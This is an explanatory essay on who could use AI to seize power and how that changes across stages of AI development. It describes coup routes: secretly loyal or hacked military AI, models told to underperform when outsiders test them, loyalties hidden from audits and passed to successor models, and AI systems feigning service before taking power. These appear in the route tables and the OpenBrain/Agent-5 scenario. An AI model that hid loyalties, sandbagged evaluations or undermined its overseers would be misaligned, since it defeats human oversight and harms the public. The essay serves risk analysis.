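# Who could use AI to seize power, and how the answer changes as AI develops

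## Who are the candidates, and what stages of AI development are meant?

AI-enabled power concentration is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by one person or a small group to gain control that others can no longer check or reverse. They might control a government, an army, an economy or, in the most extreme versions, most of the world. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people who work on reducing the risk (*Extreme power concentration*). Much of their writing consists of arguments and invented scenarios, because nobody has yet seized a country this way.

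Other definitions are stricter than the one above. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, requires three things: AI helps an actor acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest it. 80,000 Hours sets the bar higher still, at a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Seizing a powerful government might be only a step towards that. The definition above includes the capture of a single country, provided that the people and institutions there cannot undo it. This seems more useful because, as the research organisation Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a successful coup in the country with the best AI could end in effective control over the rest of the world.

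Having market power is different from seizing power, though it can lead to it. A firm has market power when it can charge more, or offer worse terms, than competition would allow. Its customers lose money, but they keep their votes and their courts, and a legislature can still break the firm up. AI hardware companies have a lot of market power. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and say that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. But a model's position at the frontier of quality and price lasts only a few months, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026). 80,000 Hours also points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

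Still, some companies have captured a state or taken on some of the features of one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, cites the East India Company and American companies of the late nineteenth-century Gilded Age as examples. The economist Anton Korinek and his coauthor Jai Vipra find economies of scale and scope that may push the AI industry toward fewer firms, and discuss how that could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power.

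Ordinary political influence also doesn't meet the definition. A lobbyist needs an official to agree, and the official can change their mind, lose an election or face an inquiry. But the boundary between influence and seizing power is blurry. If a government drew most of its revenue from one AI company and ran its ministries on that company's systems, officials could still legally refuse the company but might never dare to.

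### Why AI changes the position of rulers

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Forethought observes that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions, and a broad workforce to produce what the state spends. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak or resign, and workers can strike. Large projects and companies also depend on cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. 80,000 Hours notes that the organisers of such efforts have to convince their people that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

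Whether people refuse to help someone seize power depends partly on what they expect others to do. Forethought argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and believe that other soldiers are too. Anyone attempting a coup therefore has to win over many people at once, each of whom is watching what the others do. Stead and Hobbs also point to the inner circle of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove a head of state, and to the boards and executives who play the same role in a company.

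AI may remove the need for this cooperation. A fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that, in Amodei's view, professionally trained people would be more likely to object to. Software that did a ministry's work would not leak information or stop work in protest unless someone had built it to. After a seizure of power, strikes would lose their force because machines did the work, and the new ruler could dispense even with the people who had helped. The need for cooperation could also fade more slowly, without a coup. Governments look after their citizens partly because healthy, contented citizens work and pay taxes, and 80,000 Hours argues that this incentive would disappear if AI companies supplied the revenue instead.

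Human refusal was never a dependable check, since soldiers have often fired on crowds and officials have often approved illegal orders. Replacing people with machines also need not remove the check, because engineers could train the machines to refuse such orders. Forethought expects strong pressure to do this, especially in armies and governments, and does not think AI systems will be slavishly loyal by default. But it worries that leaders will push for obedience, that nobody will manage to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis when two authorities disagree about the law, and that a war scare will cut scrutiny short. The argument therefore depends on whether the machines would refuse the orders that the people they replaced would have refused. That is partly up to institutions, which mostly haven't decided yet.

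### Means, motive and opportunity

Detectives ask whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity, and the same questions help to compare people who might seize power. Means are whatever an actor can use to take power, including AI systems, money, weapons, legal authority and loyal personnel. Motive is an actor's reasons to want power, or to fear that someone else will take it. Opportunity is a situation in which an attempt could succeed because checks are weak or absent, or because the people responsible for them are unaware of it.

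A colonel in a country without AI might have the means, motive and opportunity for a coup. His means are his regiment and its armoured vehicles. His motive could be ambition, or fear after hearing that a rival general intends to move first and arrest him. His opportunity comes in a week when the president is abroad and the other garrisons are unsure whose orders to follow. If any one of the three is missing, there is probably no coup. If the other garrisons were alert, for example, he would wait and might never act.

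The means a candidate needs also depend on the opportunity available. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Motive is harder to observe than means or opportunity, and it may not exist yet. Forethought suspects that some leaders would contemplate seizing power only once they had a clear opportunity. If so, a leader's good character today is weak evidence of how that leader would act in a position that nobody has held before.

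### The candidates

Forethought's three main candidates are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The other candidates usually listed are smaller players and AI systems themselves.

Frontier developers are the companies or projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. Their leaders have the models, often months before the public sees them, and direct the computing power that runs them. These leaders have no armed force and no legal authority over anyone outside their firms.

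Heads of state have legal authority, public money and, in many countries, formal command of the armed forces. But most lack frontier AI of their own, and they still need officials and soldiers to go along with an illegal order. They would typically seize power through an executive coup, in which a lawful head of government removes the checks on their own power. The researcher Tom Davidson confirms in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that this is the same as a "self-coup" or *autogolpe*.

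Senior military officers directly command weapons and trained units, but they have no lawful claim to govern and cannot be sure that their troops would follow them against their own government.

Mid-tier actors are smaller states, firms and armed groups without frontier AI of their own. They have money, fighters and whatever AI others sell, publish or fail to guard. The OECD reports that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China.

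AI systems have skills and whatever access people give them. The companies that make them already give them wide access, and according to Amodei, AI systems write most of the code there. They have no property, legal standing or forces of their own, and they run on machines that people own. People disagree about whether any AI system has, or will have, a motive to seize power. An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining lasting control against the wishes of all humans.

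These candidates can depend on or deceive one another. A president may need a chief executive to provide the models, and the chief executive may need the president's protection. Forethought also describes a coup that succeeds for a while, until the AI systems that carried it out, which were only pretending to serve the winner, take power for themselves.

There is no agreed ranking of the candidates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* discusses an earlier essay in which Dario Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with competitive AI second, other autocracies third and AI companies fourth. Mowshowitz calls the last placing "curious", and a reader may reasonably discount it because Amodei runs an AI company. To support putting an autocracy first, Amodei argues that present-day autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders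 will tolerate, and that AI would remove this limit. This argument concerns a capability that an autocracy would gain later, so it is weaker evidence about who is most dangerous before then.

### The four stages

A ranking needs a date, then, or at least a description of how far AI has come. Four stages serve for that here.

| Stage | What an observer would see | Whose refusal loses force |
|---|---|---|
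| Company-led development | Private firms build and own the most capable systems and decide who may use them; the state is a customer and a regulator | The firms' own researchers, once AI can do their work |
| State control | Officials decide what developers may train, who may use the results or who runs the projects | Company boards, executives and investors |
| Automated forces | Armed machines that need no soldiers exist in numbers large enough to take and hold a capital | Soldiers and junior officers |
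| Automated industry | Machines build and run most factories, including the factories that make more machines; output climbs while the workforce does not | Workers |

Dividing AI development into stages is a working tool, and the stages can overlap, change order or not happen at all. A country could deploy automated military units while private firms still led in AI, or a state could control its AI developers from the start. Automated factories might arrive decades after everything else. State control also comes in degrees. A government can steer AI companies through contracts, orders, licences or equity stakes without owning them outright, which is often called soft nationalisation.

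The threshold for the third stage is lower than its name suggests. If a few battalions have been enough for a coup, the equivalent in machines might be too, even with the rest of the army still human. In April 2025 Forethought judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for someone to stage a coup by hacking them. The fourth stage could bring an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth in physical production once machines can build and run the machines that make more machines.

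Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, is not in the table, although it may matter more than any single row. It could start a feedback loop in which each generation produces a better one sooner, and a lead of a few months over rivals might then become a very large gap in capability. It would also reduce the number of human staff who could notice or object to what their employer was doing. Both effects favour whoever is in charge at the time, through exclusive access (a few people able to use AI capabilities that nobody else has) and secret loyalty (an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent owner). 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the loop might never start, or might end quickly and let rivals catch up.

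AI research could become automated in either the first stage or the second, because automation depends on technical progress, not on who owns the laboratory. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a private company called Apex AI automates its research in 2029. Rivals follow within months, and the American government, afraid of China, then merges all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. By then Apex has enough of a lead to obtain three of the nine seats and to supply the council's security systems and AI advisers, which secretly favour Apex. In Forethought's hypothetical scenario, the government centralises AI development first, in 2030, and appoints a director with broad authority. Research is then automated under him. He replaces his human researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and eventually uses the army's robots against the president.

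The two stories show why the order of automation and state control matters, though they aren't evidence that events will happen that way. If automation comes first, the state takes over something the company's leaders have already shaped. If state control comes first, those leaders may have lost their chance to seize power, but the head of state doesn't necessarily gain one, because someone else may run the project day to day.

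In late 2026 the United States is in the first stage, with parts of the second already visible. Private firms still build and own the leading models. But in July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. In October a new federal body told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December six companies and US officials agreed on the end of the year as the date for hiring external auditors of model safety. The companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves.

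## Why would the order of the candidates change from stage to stage?

The order could change because every route to power needs something that exists only at some stages, and most routes suit some candidates better than others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the main routes in Forethought's April 2025 report. They think three things would make a coup easier: singular loyalty (an AI system openly built to obey one person or a small group), secret loyalty and exclusive access.

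AI systems with either kind of loyalty can carry out a coup only if a government or an army uses them. A system completely loyal to its company's chief executive is not much use against a president if it only writes software. But people with exclusive access could plan a political campaign, break into a network or design weapons, even if no ministry had ever bought an AI system.

A chief executive could plant the decisive hidden loyalties during company-led development, but gain nothing from them until the army has automated. Once the chief executive has replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI systems, they could order those systems to hide a loyalty in the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Forethought warns that by the time an army tests the result, the compromised systems may have put extensive effort into passing.

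### The routes and their requirements

Forethought describes four ways to carry out a coup with military AI and looks at how AI could help with older kinds of coup. It doesn't assign these routes to stages, so the last column below is an inference from what each route needs.

| Route | What it needs | Who could use it | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient army | Autonomous weapons that put one person's orders above the law | Head of state, senior officers | Automated forces |
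| Secretly loyal army | Autonomous weapons with a hidden loyalty that the army's tests miss | Most likely the leaders of an AI company; also officials, senior employees or a foreign state | Automated forces, though preparation can start in company-led development |
| Hacked army | Autonomous weapons in wide use, and a large lead in hacking | Anyone with exclusive access, such as company leaders, a head of state or a few officials | Automated forces |
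| Secret army | Exclusive access to AI that designs weapons, and factories that need almost no people | A company leader with a near-monopoly on AI; a head of state or officer who abuses procurement | Automated industry, or earlier if a few factories are enough |
| Executive coup | Lawful office, plus much better political advice than opponents have, or obedient AI in place of officials | Head of state | Company-led development, if firms sell the government such systems; easier under state control |
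| False advice to soldiers | An army that relies on one AI adviser, and a way to hack or secretly control it | Senior officers with the best hacking tools; leaders of the company behind the adviser | Company-led development |

The secret army is the only one of the four military routes that works without the state having deployed military AI first, but it is probably not the earliest to open. In Forethought's illustration, a company first replaces all its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. The chief executive orders an army of tiny drones only after that, when the government tries to break the company up. Davidson described to AXRP a version that needs only a group of automated factories, perhaps set up as a military research project, but he said it relies on the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about what superintelligent AI could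 do. Someone who believes those claims should place this route much earlier.

Two routes need no robots, and one of them, the executive coup, doesn't even need AI. Davidson cites Venezuela, and more recently Hungary, as places where leaders have gradually removed the checks on their power. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, such a leader could enforce the law selectively against opponents or watch many more of them.

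An army holds together because of what its soldiers expect of one another, and false advice would work by changing those expectations. In Forethought's example, most of an army uses the same AI adviser because it is better than the others. A few officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The soldiers are still human and could refuse to take part, but each now believes the rest have agreed.

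The order of the candidates changes only if some gain means that others lack or lose. In the table, no route closes once it has opened, but that alone would make every candidate more dangerous with each stage and might leave their order the same.

### What moves between stages and what stays

The sociologist Michael Mann divided the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* applies his scheme to AI and notes that people can convert one kind of power into another, as when a businessman supports a politician. But the four kinds are surprisingly independent. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to become rich or famous. Today's candidates also have some kinds of power and lack others, and the stages matter because they change which candidates can get the kinds they lack.

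Davidson says company leaders will have exclusive access to the best AI systems by default, while a head of state would have to intervene substantially in the development process to get it. State control is that kind of intervention, but companies may keep their access even then. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so officials could have the right to use a system and still need the company to run it.

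In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a path on which AI companies and governments both gain power. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies their own legal and regulatory sphere. The companies absorb much of the economy, and security concerns then turn them into private-public partnerships inside the security state. Carvalho considers this extreme outcome unlikely, and it depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading companies. If it happened, it would be a little misleading to ask whether power had moved from companies to the state, because the same few people might be running both.

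A head of state has legal authority at every stage, but it matters more in the later ones. In Davidson's account, a president can argue openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have, while a company leader who wants the same obedience has to hide the model's loyalty. If someone has kept a copy of the model, a new testing method could expose that loyalty five years later. Davidson adds that an army would use hundreds of AI systems to run different equipment, and that secretly controlling all of them might be really hard.

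The best reason to expect the order to change seems to be that heads of state and company leaders face different obstacles when an army automates. The head of state needs to win an argument about who the machines should obey, while the company leader needs to fool everybody who tests the machines. Winning the argument may also be hard. Davidson expects people to object that the president could stage a coup, and the president would need enough political strength to push the plan through anyway. Some countries would resist much better than others.

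Control of physical force shifts last, from soldiers to whoever the military AI obeys. Until then, exclusive access to advanced AI may be less decisive than it sounds. Davidson said it was "a lot less clear" that a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone than with loyal military AI. He thought the most obvious use of that access would be to get advice on how to put loyal systems in place. A coup would presumably be even harder for a company leader, who has no lawful office to start from.

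Ambition tends to be a stable motive. An ambitious chief executive doesn't become less ambitious when the government takes over the laboratory. Fear changes more. In Forethought's story of a centralised American project, the director acts because he fears that Pentagon officials will weaponise his technology. A company leader who expects to lose the company next year might likewise decide to act this year. So company leaders could become more dangerous for a while as state control approaches, though they would be less dangerous once it arrived.

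### Yearly risk and total risk

An actor's peak-risk stage is the stage in which their yearly chance of seizing power is highest. It may not be the stage in which they pose the most risk overall.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that company-led development lasts one more year, in which a company leader has a 2% chance of seizing power. State control follows for four years, with a 1% chance each year that the head of state seizes power. The company leader is twice as dangerous in yearly terms, but the head of state is more likely to seize power overall. The chance of a seizure over *n* years, at a yearly chance of *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the head of state that is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, against 2% for the company leader.

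Yearly risk is the measure to use when choosing whom to watch this year, but the total matters more when planning a law or an institution that will take years to build.

A later stage also counts only if nobody has seized power before it. In the example, there is a 98% chance of reaching state control safely, so the head of state's contribution falls only slightly, from 3.94% to 3.86%. If there were a 50% chance of a seizure during company-led development, the head of state would contribute slightly less than 2%. The same reasoning applies whoever seizes power first, since a successful coup by a general would also prevent the head of state from seizing power later.

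The length of a stage can matter more. If state control lasted one year instead of four, the head of state would contribute just under 1%, and the company leader would rank first on both measures. The two contributions are equal when state control lasts a little over two years. Nobody knows the length of any stage to within two years, so a ranking by total risk is unreliable.

The calculation also assumes that risk arrives at a steady rate, which may be wrong. Some of the danger could come from a single decision, such as whose orders the first robot battalions will follow. In that case, halving the length of the stage would leave the total risk about the same and roughly double the yearly risk.

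There are few real estimates to replace the invented ones. Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, and called the number "very made up". He got there by imagining two uncertain steps at about 40% each, then wondered whether he should add the company and presidential routes together, which would make it higher. His figure covers all candidates and isn't tied to any period, so it can't be used to work out which stage is worst. Spread evenly, 10% would mean about 1% a year over ten years, or about 5% a year over two.

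### Fast progress could merge the stages

Forethought itself raises the possibility that automated AI research could make AI superhuman at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy at around the same time. A government that planned to take control of AI before anyone could misuse it might then have no time to do so.

But most of the routes need more than capable AI. An obedient army needs generals to have bought the machines, an executive coup needs a leader who lawfully holds office, and a secret army needs factories. Faster research would shorten the wait for weapons and factories, and Forethought expects it to put armies under intense pressure to deploy quickly, but it wouldn't make a company's chief executive commander-in-chief. So even if the stages merged, most of the requirements would remain.

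A rapid acceleration would strengthen the position in the ranking of whoever controls the best systems when it starts, because others would have little time to take those systems away. The distinction between yearly and total risk would also be much less useful if everything happened within a year or so.

### Power could concentrate without a seizure

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, thinks it is a mistake to look only for coups. In a December 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, she described three dynamics, and she is most worried about them in combination.

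One way to gain power is a deliberate power grab, which includes all the routes in the table. Another is through economic growth. Today a billionaire can only get so much done by hiring people, because people have particular skills and refuse some kinds of work, and very large organisations become inefficient. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies, turning wealth into labour and then into more wealth much faster than now. In an extreme version, one company or country grows so quickly that it ends up with 99% of the world's production. Hadshar says this depends on quite a big intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.

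Her third dynamic is epistemic, meaning it concerns people's ability to understand what is happening. Hardly anyone wants extreme power concentration, but people might fail to coordinate against it because events move too fast to follow, or because powerful people deliberately spread confusion.

In Hadshar's picture of the United States under these pressures, the country holds regular elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates. These groups use biased AI systems from big technology companies, so the candidates approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and voters pick whoever offers the best handouts. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. At the end of 80,000 Hours' fictional Apex AI scenario, the company's executives are strong enough to seize the governing council outright, but they don't need to because their AI systems already steer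 every major decision in their favor.

The table has no row for gradual concentration of power, which involves no single event whose yearly probability could be estimated. It still counts as AI-enabled power concentration once other people can no longer reverse it, even if nobody notices when that happens. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* also predicts that power will concentrate along a continuum as AI improves.

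The share of government revenue that comes from AI might serve as a gauge of danger that builds more gradually than a coup. Hadshar compares AI to oil, which she puts at roughly 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money came, or because 30% is low enough that the state still needs its taxpayers. If the share of revenue is what matters, the danger would rise as governments drew more of their income from AI. But these are rough figures from a conversation, and oil states differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show at what share the danger would begin.

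Hadshar's argument weakens the idea of a yearly risk more than it weakens the table. Economic and epistemic change would also make the table's routes easier to use, since a rich actor facing a confused public has less to overcome. But her argument suggests that a ranking based only on seizures puts company leaders too low, because they could gain wealth and influence over information during company-led development, without troops or public office. Hadshar and her co-author Davidson disagree about how much too low. She says that he also takes these factors seriously, but that she gives them more weight.

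### Adoption could be slow

People who see AI as a normal technology don't expect any of this to happen on the timetable the stages suggest. They expect firms and governments to adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as they did earlier technologies, with no neat handover from developers to states to armies. Carvalho discusses the related position of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who wrote in 2023 that AI would probably lower many people's wages but not create a future without work. Their book came out before today's systems, but adoption could be slow even if AI is powerful.

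Carvalho has two replies. He argues first that earlier waves of automation weren't normal either, since the industrial revolution destroyed traditional ways of life and caused so much upheaval that every advanced economy built a welfare state to contain it. His second reply is that AI automates thinking across many tasks at once, so displaced workers may have no higher-skilled work to move into. Both replies are better evidence that the effects could be large than that they would come quickly, and Carvalho accepts that progress could slow and that this time might be no different.

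Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, gave reasons to doubt that armies will adopt AI quickly: military procurement can be extremely slow, existing suppliers don't want newcomers to replace them, and people resist technology they don't understand. Hadshar agreed that procurement can be slow, but found this more worrying than reassuring, because an army that has bought little AI has had little practice in vetting it. She fears that adoption will be "slow, slow, slow, and then suddenly it's really fast". She cited the Manhattan Project, which took four or five years under the pressure of war. One wartime project is weak evidence about how armies will buy robots, but her point about practice is good and doesn't depend on knowing when adoption will speed up.

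If adoption stays slow, no one could seize power through an obedient, secretly loyal or hacked army for a long time, and probably not through a secret army either. That leaves the executive coup and, in armies that come to rely on a single AI adviser, false advice to soldiers. The head of state would be the leading candidate throughout the slow period, because the executive coup already works without AI. The normal-technology view therefore implies that the order of the candidates hardly changes.

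That world isn't necessarily safe. A yearly chance of only 0.5%, again an invented number, adds up to about 14% over thirty years. But thirty years is also long enough for courts, legislatures and armies to learn how to vet these systems, which might lower the yearly chance.

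## When are the leaders of AI companies most dangerous?

If AI spreads quickly instead, the leaders of AI companies get the first chance to misuse it, because they have the best systems before anyone else. In late 2026, misusing them wouldn't get any leader very far against a government, but it could get them much further once AI does most of a company's research. The most dangerous time is probably between that point and when officials can see what happens inside the company.

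### How a leader's means could grow

AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. Employees can often use "helpful-only" versions, which refuse very little, while the public gets more restricted ones. This access has been fairly safe so far because many people share it. A chief executive who planned to do something illegal with a model would work among staff who understood the model and could talk to a journalist.

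Forethought expects fewer people to have access to a company's best models over time. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably let fewer employees use them at full strength. Chief executives might exempt themselves, for instance by arguing that the restrictions slow them down, and employees would find it hard to stop them. Researchers need the best models to build the next ones, but once AI systems do that work, the company can let the researchers go, and perhaps only its senior leaders will still have access.

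Those leaders would then have exclusive access to a very large AI workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if the systems used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Outsiders might not know how good the systems were. When Forethought wrote in April 2025, companies had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A leader could also tell an obedient model to do badly when outsiders tested it.

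The next step would be to give the models a hidden loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the term "principal" for the actor such a model serves, and one of its examples is an executive at an AI company. The developer may be among those deceived, according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, so a chief executive could be working against their own company.

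The leader might need to instil this loyalty only once, because each generation of models could pass it on to the next. Meanwhile, the company would sell the models to banks, ministries and eventually the armed forces, and the leader would gain some hidden influence in every organisation that came to rely on them. Forethought points out that such a model could fully help the person it is loyal to while giving that person's opponents slightly bad advice.

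Insiders other than chief executives could also try this. Tom Davidson told AXRP that the employees best placed to do it are those who give a model its personality and goals, especially if they work with the colleagues who test it. He sees this as a reason to keep the two teams separate.

### How close secret loyalties are

Loyalties can be narrow or broad. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a narrow loyalty as one that appears only in specific circumstances and leads to one specific action. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and decide for itself what to do. Weapons that changed sides on command might need only something close to a narrow loyalty. But a model that had to protect a plan for years, and pass it on to successors that nobody had designed yet, would need a broad one.

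Lamerton and Roger (2026), whose work the research agenda summarises, built the narrow kind by training open-weight models to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them apart from ordinary ones under realistic conditions. This is good evidence that questioning a model isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that company executives could hide such a model, because they would also have to get past colleagues with access to the training records.

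There has also been one case in a model sold to the public. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Evidently, a model can favour the head of the company that made it without anyone plotting to make it do so.

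Nobody has demonstrated the broad kind of secret loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, concludes that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but may acquire them in the near future. Davidson strongly expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can successfully scheme for their own goals, because a system scheming alone must work out how to pass tests it has never seen, whereas a company could put a million capable AI systems to work on the problem. Even so, he thinks that during most of a rapid acceleration, a leader who asked for advice might be told "seems like you might get caught".

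The last step, in which models reach customers' systems, is already well under way, although the previous step is not yet possible. According to IAPS's *AI Integrity*, over 60% of US federal employees now use AI daily, and the research agenda reports that frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. If a loyalty becomes feasible in a few years, it might arrive in an ordinary software update, at an office long used to the supplier.

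### How a lead in months becomes a gap in capability

Whether others could detect a hidden loyalty depends partly on how far they are behind the leading company. If a rival follows the same path *L* months behind, and capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's systems are 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the rival's.

| Lead | Capability doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
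|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A company with a four-month lead has twice its rivals' capability when capability doubles every four months, and 16 times their capability when it doubles every month. If progress speeds up, the company's advantage therefore grows even if its rivals stay only four months behind.

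The gap would take a while to open. If the doubling time fell suddenly from four months to one, a company with a four-month lead would be about 3.4 times as capable as its rival after one month, and it would take four months to become 16 times as capable. If progress then slowed to its old rate, the gap would shrink back to a factor of 2 over the next four months. The leading company might therefore have only a few months to use its advantage. Forethought suggests that it might try to prolong the advantage by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

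"Sixteen times as capable" is imprecise because nobody has a single scale for capability. A system that can handle tasks sixteen times as long isn't sixteen times as good at overthrowing a government. The gap matters for a coup if it is wide enough for the leader's systems to hide things that no one else's systems can find, and nobody knows how wide that is.

### A chief executive who takes over quietly

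*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a fictional scenario that follows these steps to the end. Alex Kastner wrote it with the AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI progress becoming extremely fast during 2027. He uses the same dates to be concrete, but expects the main dynamics to apply on other timelines.

By July 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers better than any human. Its chief executive expects the government to realize soon how powerful they are and push him aside. He wants a good future for humanity, and he also likes being in control. He wouldn't dare ask an engineer for help with something possibly treasonous, but he can ask a model that never refuses and keeps no record of what he asks.

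In August he persuades a few compliant employees to give him extra access, on the pretext of looking for spies. His AI systems then make the next generation, Agent-4, secretly loyal to him. He acts because he thinks the chance will soon be gone and he can decide later whether to use that loyalty. This seems psychologically realistic, and it means a leader might prepare a coup without having firmly decided to stage one.

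A little later, the president sets up an oversight committee, and the chief executive loses his special access and becomes one of several members. But the committee takes advice from Agent-4. In early 2028 the government merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain's. The heads of the rival companies are suspicious and insist on auditing OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-5, with their own weaker AI, but they find nothing. By the end of the year Agent-5 is working throughout the economy and has designed software for autonomous weapons, leaving hidden weaknesses in it that the Pentagon misses. It also improves the chief executive's public image and quietly undermines his opponents. The president has become a figurehead, so the chief executive never needs to stage a coup.

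Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI systems don't take over themselves. The estimates would be higher if they included small groups. The unconditional chance is the estimate multiplied by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover. If that chance were 50%, a number chosen only for illustration, the range would be 1% to 10%. The guesses have no time limit, and they differ by a factor of ten within one team that shares most of its assumptions. They are weak evidence of how likely this outcome is, but reasonable evidence that informed people take the possibility seriously.

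### Where the scenario could break

The scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, and that nobody can reliably check what goals a system has. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in some tension. If nobody can check a system's goals, it is hard to see how the chief executive could be sure that he had set them as he intended. Kastner adds that safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be pessimistic about the first assumption, and that it may well be false. If giving AI the right goals proved so hard that governments had to coordinate a slowdown, officials would probably be working inside the companies, and a takeover by a chief executive would be less likely.

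A would-be dictator also has a personal reason to worry about AI takeover, because he can't tell from the outside whether an AI system is loyal to him or is using him and will turn on him later. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that this might deter company leaders, who already have comfortable lives. Even a leader who was 95% sure of an AI system's loyalty would be accepting a 5% chance of handing the world to it. Davidson wasn't convinced, because a company that had already decided its model was safe enough to sell widely might see little extra risk in making it loyal to the boss. But he conceded that a plotter would want to get the model into the army faster than rival companies got theirs in, and that a leader who worried about losing control of AI would hesitate to do that. So the risk deters only leaders who take AI takeover seriously, and they may not be the ones most likely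 to attempt a coup.

Rivals are another obstacle. Kastner assumes that one company is well ahead, by three to six months, of its American competitors when he starts to worry about its leaders, and he says that a small group would find it harder to act alone if others stayed close. Davidson thinks that two companies might be enough to remove much of the danger. Each could audit the other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could have one company's AI operate a robot and let the other's shut it down. OpenBrain's rivals do carry out an audit, but it fails because their AI is too weak. If AI had progressed more slowly, rivals the same number of months behind would have had much better tools.

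The plot also depends on poor security. OpenBrain let its chief executive collect permissions, switch off monitoring and use an unrestricted model in private. The AI Futures Project thinks a suitably concerned government could prevent this, and that doing so would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from developing bad goals of their own. That seems right on the technical side, but it is harder to predict whether a government would become concerned in time. In the story, the government becomes concerned a few months late.

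When Kastner posted *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that gentle influence could achieve so much. The reader guessed that slightly sabotaging opponents and slightly biasing the media would raise the odds of success at most tenfold, for example from 1:1,000 to 1:100. The reader added that TikTok was probably never in a position to put a pro-Beijing candidate in power, but agreed that the plan would more likely than not succeed with an AI wildly superhuman at politics, as Agent-5 is supposed to be. Kastner replied that an AI merely as good as the best human politicians might manage it, if it knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. Another reader said that research shows how to nudge large groups, but that there is no evidence of AI getting particular individuals to do particular things.

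The sceptics have the stronger argument, at least about AI that is only somewhat better than people. If they are right, the chief executive couldn't take power quietly, but according to the scenario he could probably still use the hidden weaknesses in the army's weapons to stage a military coup. He would have to wait until the army had automated enough for those weaknesses to matter.

### How far companies had got by late 2026

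AI does a quickly growing share of AI research, by the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

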